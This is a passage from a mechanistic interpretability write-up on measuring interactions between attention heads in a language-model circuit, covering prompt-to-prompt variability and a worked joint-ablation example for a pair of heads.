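Explaining why a head has a large interaction is harder. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the signs largely because Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads' roles, partly by ablating groups of them. In a new task, a positive INT could belong to a head that detects a repeated name or to one that pushes the model towards the wrong answer. PIE helps distinguish the two, but only joint ablations show which other heads are involved.

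The effects also vary a lot from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE is larger than its average. The confidence interval for L9H9's NIE implies a standard deviation of about 0.6, twice its average of 0.294, so replacing this head's output probably helped on a fair number of prompts. The averages look precise because they come from 1,000 pairs of prompts, but the uncertainty about new wordings may be larger.

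A test of pairing can use the same approach with $D$ in place of Anna's lead, where $D$ is the part of the pairing effect that disappears in an ablation. Suppose $D$ is 0.1 for F, 0.1 for G and 0.9 for both together. The interaction is then $0.9 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.7$, which the researcher should compare with the interactions in control pairs from the same layers. If it is clearly larger, this supports a claim about F and G as a pair, even though neither would have passed a screen of single heads.
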